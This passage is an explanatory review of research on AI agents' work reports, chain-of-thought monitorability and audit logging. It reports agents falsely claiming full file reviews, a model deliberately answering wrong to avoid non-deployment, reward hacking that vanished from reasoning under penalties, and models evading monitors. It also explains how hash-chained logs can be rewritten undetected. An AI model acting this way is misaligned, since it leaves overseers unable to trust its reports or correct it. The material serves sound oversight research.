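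The share of episodes involving inaccurate reports rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but this is weak evidence that agents' reports were getting worse. Problems per user message fell over the same period, so inaccurate reports could have become less common even as their share of episodes rose. Command-line sessions also became a larger part of the data, and their episodes involved inaccurate reports more often than those in code editors (26.7% compared with 20.4%). The rise was not statistically significant within either setting.

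The method relies on developers' complaints, so it misses every false report that the developer believed, silently corrected or never checked. Yang and colleagues' sample does not depend on complaints. However, the two studies do not independently confirm each other, because they share some sessions and Yang's team started its analysis of challenged claims from Tang's annotations.

Correcting a false claim adds to the oversight burden. In 286 cases that Yang and colleagues followed, correction took an average of 4.3 further turns from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, with medians of three turns and 5.6 minutes. These times leave out the gaps before each user message, when the developer may have been reading, testing or working out what to ask.

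### When an omission matters

A good summary should leave out most of what an agent did. In the survey task, the researcher does not need to know how many times the agent opened the file or that it fixed an error in its own program. A report that covered every action would take as long to read as the log. A report with an omission score of 0.91 could therefore be excellent, or it could leave out the rule about duplicate addresses.

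The two omissions differ in whether the missing fact would change what the reader does next. The researcher might reject the average after learning about the address rule, but not after learning about a repeated file read. A measure based on this distinction would give more weight to actions that could change the reader's decision. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 1,148 commands, 0.3% of the total, that matched patterns for irreversible operations such as deleting folders. Reporting these commands matters far more than reporting most of the other 354,794.

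Experiments can directly test whether agents' reports leave out important facts by hiding something in the task that the reader would want to know about. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of files and explain how they had scoped the review. The researchers planted defects in the files, such as a problem in a payments service, and used the logs to see which files each agent had opened. They counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it.

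In 68% of 1,140 runs by twelve recent models, the agent left at least one file unread. Of these incomplete reviews, 80% were misleading because the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not disclose that it hadn't.

| What the agent did and disclosed | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
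| Left files unread but claimed a full review | 409 | 58% |

Agents that admitted they had not checked every file missed the most defects, partly because many of these admissions came in the task with the hardest defects to find. But their readers knew the review was incomplete and could ask for the rest. Agents that wrongly said they had checked everything missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that did check every file, and their readers would have no reason to look again.

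Smyth and colleagues designed the five tasks to demand thorough reading and made them harder when simpler ones did not produce the behaviour, so the 80% figure probably does not apply to routine work. More reading did not guarantee more honest reporting. When the researchers required agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents, more runs covered every file, but at least 83% of the incomplete reviews from each model were still misleading.

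Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial work or failure. One of the nine also left out four tasks on which the agent's own tests had shown worse results. The numbers are small, but reviewers with limited time may do better to check claims of completion first.

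Agents could also respond to pressure for accuracy by reporting less. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out, and propose comparing overstated, faithful and overcautious reports of the same work. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plug-in with a simulated version of its host program, then assured the user that the plug-in should start normally. It hung the next time the user tried it. An overcautious agent might have left out the test, whereas a faithful one would have reported that the simulated test passed and that nobody had yet tried the plug-in in the real program.

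## How far an agent's written reasoning reveals its intent

Agents write their plans and self-reports for a reader. They write their reasoning earlier, while still working out what to do, so it may contain intentions that never appear in the report. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives an example from a test of cybersecurity knowledge. The researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it turned out to know too much. While choosing an answer, the model wrote, "So choose C to be wrong." Someone who saw only the answer would have taken it for an ordinary mistake.

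### Why hard tasks may leave reasons in the text

A language model produces each word by passing its input through a fixed number of layers of computation. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, using its written reasoning as working memory. This is a central argument of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes. An elaborate deception would take many steps, and some of them should appear in the text, where a monitor could find them.

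The usual method of training is another reason to think that written reasoning reveals an agent's intent. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), developers reward a reasoning model for its final answer and neither reward nor penalise the text before it. The model therefore gets no reward for making its reasoning look respectable, and training favours whatever text helps it reach the answer.

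Neither argument guarantees that the text will include the reason for a particular action. In the survey example, dropping the rows with no wage takes a single step, so the agent can do it without writing why. A model can also write out pages of arithmetic without saying why it chose the method, or settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards. Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring written reasoning alongside other safety methods, and warn that changes in how companies build and train models could make the reasoning less informative.

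### Faithfulness and monitorability

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the real causes of what the agent does. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to predict or detect a particular behaviour, such as a harmful action.

Reasoning can be faithful or monitorable without being both. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder because a web page told it to, but writes that it is freeing disk space. The reasoning is unfaithful, but a monitor can still learn from it that a deletion is coming. Guan and colleagues give the opposite case, in which a model reasons faithfully in French and the monitor does not understand French. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the agent.

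Guan and colleagues argue that oversight mostly needs monitorability, not faithfulness. This is convincing when the aim is to stop a harmful action, because a monitor can do that without knowing the cause, but less so when someone has to decide whether to trust the agent with the next task. A developer who believes the agent's explanation about disk space will buy more storage, and the agent will keep following instructions it finds on web pages.

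Monitorability is also easier to measure. Researchers can set up a task in which they know what the agent did and check whether a monitor finds out, but they cannot observe all the causes of a model's answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler check, in which an AI model rates the reasoning for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person could follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored highly in 2025. The method measures how models reason by default, and Emmons and colleagues say it does not replace tests of models trying to evade a monitor.

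### Early experiments with hints and penalties

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning faithfully reflects how they reach their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a user's suggestion, an answer hidden in the question's data, or a note that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorized access. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

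"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" measured how often models mentioned a hint in the prompt when it had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. When the hint presented the answer as information obtained through unauthorized access, the figures were 41% and 19%. The paper also describes training models in six settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to exploit the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

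These results show that a model's failure to mention misbehaviour in its written reasoning is not evidence of innocence. They are weaker evidence about complicated misbehaviour, because a model can copy an answer from a hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write anything down.

In an experiment OpenAI published in March 2025, a coding agent learned during training to reward hack, which means earning a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, the agent could end a program before the tests finished, or skip the tests. A monitor that had access to the agent's reasoning as well as its actions caught 95% of these hacks, compared with 60% for one that had access only to the actions. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than the agent.

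The researchers then subtracted points whenever the monitor found suspicious reasoning. After a little of this training, the agent cheated less and solved more tasks properly. After more training, it went back to cheating at a substantial rate, and the monitor could no longer find the intention to cheat in its written reasoning.

### How researchers score monitorability

Guan and colleagues built a broader set of tests, with 24 task environments of three types.

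| Type of test | What the researchers set up | What the monitor has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They add a cue to the prompt, such as a hint or a patient's own diagnosis, and compare the answers with and without it | That the cue influenced the answer |
| Process | They choose maths and physics problems with only a few known routes to the solution | That the model took one of those routes |
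| Outcome | They set tasks in which misbehaviour leaves a definite sign, such as code that cannot honestly pass its tests | The misbehaviour |

One of the process problems asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, given its lifetime and the distance it travels. Experts identified three ways to solve it, all of which use relativity. If the model gets the speed right, it almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find that method in the model's text.

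The score is:

**g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate**

The true positive rate is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent runs that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80% of misbehaving runs and doesn't flag 95% of innocent runs scores 0.76, the product of the two rates. Flagging every run scores 0, and flagging runs by coin toss scores 0.25.

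The researchers rejected F1, the measure used earlier to compare reports with logs, because it changes with how often the agent misbehaves. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of bad runs and 99% of good ones has an F1 of 0.99 if half the runs are bad, but only about 0.17 if one in a thousand is. Its g-mean², the product of those two rates, is 0.98 in both cases, so researchers can use it to compare an agent that often cheats with one that rarely does.

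Because of that stability, the score doesn't show how many false alarms reviewers would face. If 100 runs in 100,000 are bad, this monitor, despite its nearly perfect score, raises 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Reviewers would have to dismiss about ten false alarms for every real one.

Intervention tests need an adjustment because a model may choose the hinted answer without being influenced by the hint. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model without the hint guesses among four options and picks the hinted one 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks the hinted answer in 85% of runs. The hint was responsible for 80 of those 85 points, but the researchers see only the two totals and can be sure only of the 60-point difference. They therefore give the monitor a perfect sensitivity score if it flags at least 60/85,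 or 71%, of the hinted answers. A monitor could miss a quarter of the cases in which the hint mattered and still get a perfect score, so scores on these tests are somewhat too high.

In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released most of the datasets and the scoring code, which allows other developers to run the same tests.

### Reasoning compared with actions

Guan and colleagues gave a monitor, usually OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking, either an agent's reasoning alone, its tool calls and final answers alone, or everything. The monitor generally did best with everything. It did far better with only the reasoning than with only the actions, for which the researchers describe monitorability as generally quite low. This difference is plausible because an innocent and a malicious edit can look alike in a log, while the reasoning may include the purpose.

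Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Developers can often match a large model that reasons briefly by running a smaller one for longer. The smaller model's reasoning is easier to monitor, but it takes more computing time and may be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a monitorability tax. It estimated the tax from a family of models that it trained only once each, and one of them did not fit the trend.

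Monitorability also varied with the type of behaviour. It was very low in tests of sycophancy, in which a model judged real stories about personal disputes and tended to agree with the user. This result is expected under the argument from working memory, because agreeing with someone takes no intermediate steps. Monitors also missed more when an agent with broken tools falsely claimed success or did not disclose the failure. Such false claims resemble the unfaithful work reports in the previous section, so reasoning is less useful for detecting one of the most common problems with agents' records.

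OpenAI found no material decline in monitorability over two large training runs in 2025, and a slight rise in the early steps. It warned that much larger runs might have a different effect.

### Newer models need to write less

In 2026, researchers began to track how well agents can solve problems without writing out the steps and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Either ability could make that reasoning less informative.

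In March 2026, models seemed to have little control over their written reasoning. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* gave models problems with rules for the text they wrote, such as reasoning about genetics without the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules in 2.7% of its reasoning and 61.9% of its final outputs. Larger models had more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning. OpenAI, which collaborated on the study, concluded that this control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that time.

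Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was already an exception. In October 2026, Cheng pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that it had more control over its reasoning than any current model. Nobody had noticed when Google released it, because the test for such control did not yet exist.

By November, OpenAI had changed its assessment and concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. It based this on models' control over their written reasoning and their ability to solve problems without written steps, both of which are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that training by trial and reward can increase control, as can training on text that other models wrote. It also reports that models solve more without written steps when the base model, the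 version before this later training, is better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect.

The link between better prediction and less monitorable reasoning is awkward for developers, because better prediction is a basic goal of building a language model. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles evidence for the link and calls on every leading company to publish how the two are related in its own models.

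The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar changes while testing models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that support monitoring are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best model tested.

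Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use. In a separate simulation, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

Companies' own test results agree with AISI's. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports that monitorability fell markedly for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was watching. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote the 2025 position paper, has warned of a race into unmonitorability.

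Written reasoning can still be valuable. AISI judges monitoring most useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, and many agent tasks last far longer than 40 minutes. But a model that can do 40 minutes of mathematics without writing out its reasoning can also guess a ticket price or decide what counts as a duplicate address that way. Written reasoning is therefore least certain to include the small, undisclosed decisions that reviewers missed in earlier experiments.

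### An accidental penalty at Google

Google reported a new case of hidden reward hacking in October 2026, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google could compare the beginning of the run with the end.

Cheng quotes the passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that gives the details. The run was small and "not part of any production model", so it was not Argon's own training run.

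| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Share of reward hacks with no mention in the reasoning | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the solutions contained 26% more signs of cheating. A developer who relied on the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

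If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of cheating, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while hacks with some mention of the shortcut would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Much of the drop in vocabulary may therefore have come from runs in which the model still mentioned the shortcut, but more briefly or in blander words.

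At the end of training, the agent's reasoning still contained some mention of almost two-thirds of the hacks. A careful monitor might have caught these, but a simple search for suspicious words would have done much worse.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training in a comparable run that Google did after it had stopped the penalty from reaching the reasoning. This comparison is the best evidence that the penalty caused the change, since a general drift towards shorter or vaguer reasoning should have appeared in both runs. The exact percentages may not carry over to other models, because they come from one small run and one comparison. The direction of the change matches OpenAI's experiment from the previous year, in which the penalty was deliberate.

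### Grading agents on their stated intentions

The two cases suggest a general problem with any rule that rewards agents for stating good intentions or penalizes them for stating bad ones. Suppose a passing solution earns 1 point, honest work passes 40% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. If the developer subtracts 0.8 points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, the average scores are:

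- 0.4 for honest work
- 0.2 for a shortcut that the reasoning mentions
- 1.0 for a shortcut that it does not mention

The penalty makes honest work score higher than open cheating, as the developer intended. But silent cheating still scores highest, and a larger penalty cannot change that because the penalty never applies to silent cheating. Only a check that catches the shortcut itself, such as a hidden test or an inspection of the log, can lower that score.

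Such a penalty can still work if the agent cannot take the shortcut without writing about it, or has not yet found a way to. This may be why OpenAI's penalty helped at first. The protection weakens as models learn to do more without written steps.

Companies can create the same pressure without a penalty in training. A company might choose between two agents by counting how often each one's plans trigger a monitor, or rewrite an agent's instructions until the alerts stop. Both practices favour agents that behave well, but also agents that disclose less. The danger is smaller when a monitor blocks an action because of its stated purpose, since blocking does not retrain the model. The danger grows if the agent can try again with a new explanation, or if the company later trains on the runs that passed.

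Some pressures on a model's written reasoning are harder to see. Limits on length, for example, can lead a model to write less. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained openly available models on programming tasks, using a common penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. The models learned to cheat while their reasoning described solving the problem honestly, even though the penalty did not target statements about cheating. One likely explanation is that the models had seldom written about cheating before, so honest-sounding text drew a smaller penalty.

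Google cites its accidental run as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Under that policy, developers can use the reasoning to find a fault and then fix the task, the tests or the reward, without scoring the text. The drawback is that a developer who reads an alarming thought cannot penalize it and has to find another way to change the behaviour.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) instead makes monitorability an aim of training. A reward for monitorability would be safest if it depended on whether the monitor's conclusion matched what the agent had done. The agent would then get no reward for reassuring text unless the text was accurate.

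An alarming statement of intent gives overseers a reason to look more closely, because an agent has little to gain from making one. A harmless statement is weaker evidence and does not justify ending the review, especially if the developer has trained or selected the agent for making such statements.

### Reading intent from internal activity

If an agent's written reasoning can leave out the reason for an action, researchers might look for that reason in the numbers the model computes between reading its input and writing a word. This is part of interpretability, the study of how models work internally. It is attractive for oversight because a decision has to pass through the model's internal activity even if it never appears in the text.

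Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes an influential use of interpretability in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour, the model often recognized that it was being tested, so its good behaviour might have been a response to the test. Researchers weakened the internal patterns associated with this recognition, and the model behaved worse in some tests. Reading the model's reasoning could reveal that it suspected a test, but changing its internal activity helped show how much that suspicion affected its behaviour.

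The example was one of several that influenced Nanda's thinking as the team turned to more pragmatic interpretability research. The team now favours tasks that relate to important safety problems and that researchers can test on today's models.

Some interpretability methods translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Like written reasoning, these translations can be fluent but wrong, and a reviewer has no simple way to compare them with the original numbers. OpenAI suggests that its monitorability tests could also be used to assess methods based on interpretability, since the tests compare a monitor's conclusions with known behaviour. For now, the translations are most useful as a second source of evidence. If an agent's reasoning describes an honest solution but the translation refers to deceiving a test, a reviewer has reason to investigate, even if nobody knows which account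 is right.

### What reaches the user

The measurements in this section come from monitors that read the full reasoning. Users and researchers outside the company that developed the model often see only a summary or nothing. When OpenAI compared its models with those of other developers, it could include only other developers' models whose full reasoning was available: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking.

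The evidence of an agent's intent may be one sentence among thousands of words, and a model asked to summarize the main steps could easily omit it. At the end of Google's run, the reasoning mentioned a shortcut in 64% of cases. If a summary hypothetically kept half of those mentions, the user would see one in only 32% of cases. A summary also cannot restore what the reasoning left out. It can make long reasoning quicker to read, but that would help only the people who read it at all.

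The monitor in most of Guan and colleagues' tests was also a capable AI model that examined every run to answer a specific question. A person who glances at a summary between other tasks will probably detect less. The scores are therefore better evidence of what a company could learn from its agents' reasoning than of what a user would notice.

OpenAI found that asking models follow-up questions about their work made them easier to monitor. Its researchers asked questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the new reasoning that followed. This helped most with models that had reasoned only briefly the first time. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the answers, because the models disclosed more in their reasoning than in their replies. Users can ask an agent the same questions, but they usually see only the reply.

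## How agent activity is logged and audited

The software around an agent can record what the agent did whether or not the agent mentions it, although the model can still leave its reasons out of its written reasoning. How much an auditor can establish from such a log depends on what each entry contains, which software wrote it, and whether anyone else has a record to compare it with.

### What a useful log entry holds

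Suppose the researcher in the survey example asks the agent to send the cleaned file to a colleague at another university. The agent starts a sub-agent, a second agent that handles one part of the task, and the sub-agent emails the file. A useful log entry for the email would hold these fields:

| Field | Example | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:20:07 on 4 March | Put events in order and check that approval came first |
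| Agent | Mail sub-agent, version 2.4 | Find the same agent's other actions |
| User | The researcher's account | See whose authority the agent used |
| Tool and arguments | Send email, with the recipient's address and the file | See who received what |
| Result | The mail server accepted the message | Tell a completed action from an attempt |
| Permission decision | The researcher approved this recipient and file at 14:19:52 | Check that the approval covers the action |
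| Parent task | The researcher's original request | Trace the action back to its cause |
| Model version | The exact version that responded | Find other runs that may share a fault |

A log can easily omit an action's arguments, and an auditor would then know that the agent sent an email but not who received it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out this gap in a draft internet standard on agent identity, whose seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but not details such as the recipient.

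Some actions are harder to log usefully than others. In their survey of agents that operate ordinary software, Chen and colleagues note that a shell command is often easier to audit than a mouse click. A command to delete a file includes the file's name, but the position of a click means little without a screenshot.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log more than an agent's actions, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. These entries would help explain a failure, but most would come from the agent's own text and have the same weaknesses as that text.

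### Four places to record an action

The email passes through several pieces of software, and each can keep its own record.

| Where | What it can record about the email | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's request to send the file, and the result that the agent software passes back | Whether the email really went out |
| Agent software | The request, the researcher's approval and the result | Anything the software fails to save or saves wrongly |
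| Tool gateway, a checkpoint that tool calls must pass through | The sending account, recipient, attachment and delivery time | The reason for the email, and any action that takes another route |
| Operating system | The program that ran, the file it opened and whether the program ended with an error | The purpose, and the recipient if the connection is encrypted |

Most products rely on the agent software alone to log its activity. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They used an AI model to read the source code, and a model from a second company also found no such record.

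Unaltered logs also had gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent three at once, the software rejected the message and saved neither the message nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, the log lacked tool calls that the model had requested. The rejected calls never ran, but an auditor could not tell from the log that the agent had attempted them. Of 365 unaltered logs from five agents, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

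Dai and colleagues then kept a second record outside the agent software, covering the software's messages to and from the model and the programs it ran. They altered 66 logs by removing, changing or inventing an entry, and compared each with the second record using rules fixed in advance. The comparison detected 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In a separate test, people who read logs without a second record flagged 37% of the altered ones and 10% of the unaltered ones.

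Each collection point captured something the others missed. In 14 runs, the researchers had the agent software change any failed test result to a pass before the model or the log received it, so the message traffic also contained the false result. The operating system's record exposed the change in all 11 runs in which a test failed, because it showed that the test program had ended with an error. The model provider's copy was useful because the company running the agent could not edit it. All 708 stored calls matched the second record exactly.

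These runs lasted at most seven minutes, and the agents could reach the model only through the recording software. On a developer's own laptop, an agent may have many ways to act that no gateway covers.

### How linked hashes reveal changes

A second record helps only if nobody can alter it afterwards. The usual protection is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard function computes from a piece of data. Any change to the data gives a different hash. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple log in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

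**hashₙ = H(entryₙ joined to hashₙ₋₁)**

H is the hash function, and the first entry uses a fixed starting value. With made-up hashes, shortened to four characters, a log might look like this:

| Entry | Action | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the survey file | start | 7c1e |
| 2 | Deleted 400 rows | 7c1e | b093 |
| 3 | Emailed the file | b093 | 52fa |

Suppose someone later wants to hide the size of the deletion.

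1. They change "400" to "40" in entry 2. An auditor who recomputes the hash gets d418 instead of b093 and knows that the entry has changed.
2. They replace the stored hash with d418. Entry 3 still contains b093 as its previous hash, so the link between the two entries is broken.
3. They recompute entry 3 and every entry after it. The chain is now consistent again, and the auditor finds nothing wrong.

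One defence against a complete rewrite of the log is to compute the hashes with a secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested this on logs of ten entries and detected all 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries. But the deletions removed an entry from the middle of the log. Cutting entries off the end leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, so an auditor also needs to know what the latest hash should be.

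The key doesn't protect the log from whoever holds it. Another defence is to regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the organization. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that keeps its log on a separate machine from the agent, operators can copy that hash to storage that nobody can overwrite. A privileged user could still rewrite the whole log, and the change could be detected only by checking the log against the copied hash.

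Tamper-evident logging does not show that a log was complete or true to begin with. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one agent's software and made the software write false logs, leaving out a message in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. All 28 chains passed verification. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents another tamper-evident log, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

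Zhao proves the general point by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends an unapproved email and doesn't log it. The log and its hashes are identical in both cases, so no method of reading the log can tell them apart, but a mail gateway that records every email would have a record of the third.

Log entries can also be lost by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that 9.66% of entries disappeared without warning when two programs wrote to one log at the same time, and 31.32% disappeared when eight did. Those rates come from one system, but they show why an auditor should not treat a missing entry as proof of concealment.

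Reviewers can learn little about intent even from an intact log, because harmful and innocent actions can leave identical entries. An approval entry shows that someone clicked a button, and testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

### Following work from one agent to another

Several agents may work on one request, sometimes in different companies' systems. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes giving agents identifiers so that others can tell which agent took an action and who is responsible for it. The identifier could be a label on each request an agent sends to a website. It could also link to an "agent card" describing the underlying model, this copy's tools and permissions, and its user, developer and operator.

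Developers have to choose which actions carry an identifier, who can see it, and whether it points to a particular agent or only shows that an agent was involved. A bank that receives a payment request may need to know whose agent sent it, while someone who receives a routine enquiry may only need to know that it came from an agent.

Sub-agents complicate this. Chan and colleagues warned that stopping a harmful agent might require stopping every agent it had started, and that there was no method for determining when an agent had created another. Software that records each handover solves part of the problem. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does, represents each operation as a span. A span has a start, an end and a link to the operation that caused it, called its parent. For the researcher's email, the spans would be:

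- Span 1: the request starts the main agent.
- Span 2, with span 1 as its parent: the main agent calls the mail sub-agent.
- Span 3, with span 2 as its parent: the sub-agent sends the email.

An auditor who starts with the email can follow the parent records back to the request. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises developers to give each sub-agent its own name and to record the handover on the calling agent's side.

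OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation it belongs to, the model requested, and the model that generated the response. Only the operation type and model provider are always required. The fields for agents don't include the user's identity or permission decisions, so a developer who wants a full audit record has to add them.

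The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, still labelled them as in development, and had made no official release by 21 August. Even a finished format would not make one company pass its identifiers on to another. The Singapore Consensus gives that responsibility to whoever runs the software that distributes work among the agents, but when agents from two companies deal with each other directly, there may be no such operator.

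### An audit from question to finding

Zhao works through an audit of a fictional firm that says "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The auditor first restates this claim so that it can be checked against records. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends an email. The audit covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. It uses three logs, written by the agent, the approval server and the mail gateway.

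To rebuild the sequence of events, the auditor matches entries from the three logs by identifier, time and attachment hash. For one email, the server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, the agent sent the message at 10:02:14, and the gateway delivered it a second later. The recipient and attachment match in all three logs, so this email met the policy.

Auditors compare the agent's action with the user's request and the agent's permissions. Another email went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the approval server has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, the firm's claim is false. In an ordinary audit, this comparison also helps auditors find overreach, because they check whether the user's request called for the action at all.

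The records leave two questions open. The server lost its log for the hour in which the agent sent a third email, so the auditor cannot tell whether anyone approved it. The gateway also recorded four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log has only three. Other people may have used that account, so the auditor cannot tell who sent the fourth. Zhao recommends reporting both questions as undecided and naming the record that would have settled each one.

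One unapproved email would disprove the firm's claim, but verifying the claim requires matching every email the gateway delivered in March to an approval. Zhao therefore suggests that a person approve a defined batch of emails through the server instead of confirming each one in the chat window. This reduces the number of prompts and leaves better evidence.

The auditor traces the claims in the agent's self-report to evidence. If the agent reported that all tests passed, the auditor looks for the command that ran them, its result, and the version of the code it tested.

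Zhao's case is a teaching example with invented records, and nobody has measured how long such an audit takes or how often auditors reach the right answer. The case also involves only a handful of emails, whereas auditors dealing with thousands of actions have to check a sample.

### How much a sample can find

If a fraction *p* of actions is harmful, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one harmful action is:

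**Chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

When 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 300 contains at least one harmful action about 26% of the time. Raising that chance to 95% requires a sample of 2,995, which would take nearly 17 hours to read at 20 seconds per action. If auditors recognize only half of the harmful actions they see, they will find one in a sample of 300 only about 14% of the time.

A clean sample is therefore weak reassurance. If reviewers find no problems in 300 actions, the true rate could still be almost 1 in 100 at the usual 95% confidence level, about ten times the rate in the example.

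Auditors can find far more risky actions by selecting for risk than by sampling at random. A random sample of 300 actions from the coding sessions in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* would contain about one of the 1,148 apparently irreversible commands. At 20 seconds each, an auditor could read all 1,148 in less than seven hours, while reading every action would take almost 2,000 hours.

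Auditors also need random samples, because their rules for flagging risky calls will be incomplete. A rule that detects destructive commands, for example, would miss an email sent to the wrong person. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 tool calls, 100 of them harmful, and a rule flags 2,000 calls that include 60 of the harmful ones. If the auditor reads 200 of the flagged calls, about six will be harmful. The other 40 harmful calls are spread among 98,000 unflagged ones, and a random sample of 100 of those would almost certainly contain none of them. But if the rule misses a fault that affects 5% of the unflagged calls, a sample of that size would contain an example more than 99% of the time.

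Random samples of logged actions let auditors estimate how common a problem is, which they cannot do using only actions selected because they looked suspicious. Random sampling is also harder to evade, because an agent or attacker that learns the rules for flagging actions still can't avoid a random draw.

### What deployed agents disclose

Users and outside auditors depend on what products record and publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025.

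Ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed trace of actions and visible reasoning. Another six showed summarized reasoning without detailed tool calls. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. For many agents aimed at businesses, it was unclear from public documents whether customers could monitor individual runs.

Agents were also hard to identify from outside. Only seven had stable, published technical details that a website could use to recognize them, and six were designed to resemble ordinary browser traffic. Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its web requests, which lets a website confirm where they came from. For 21 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI.

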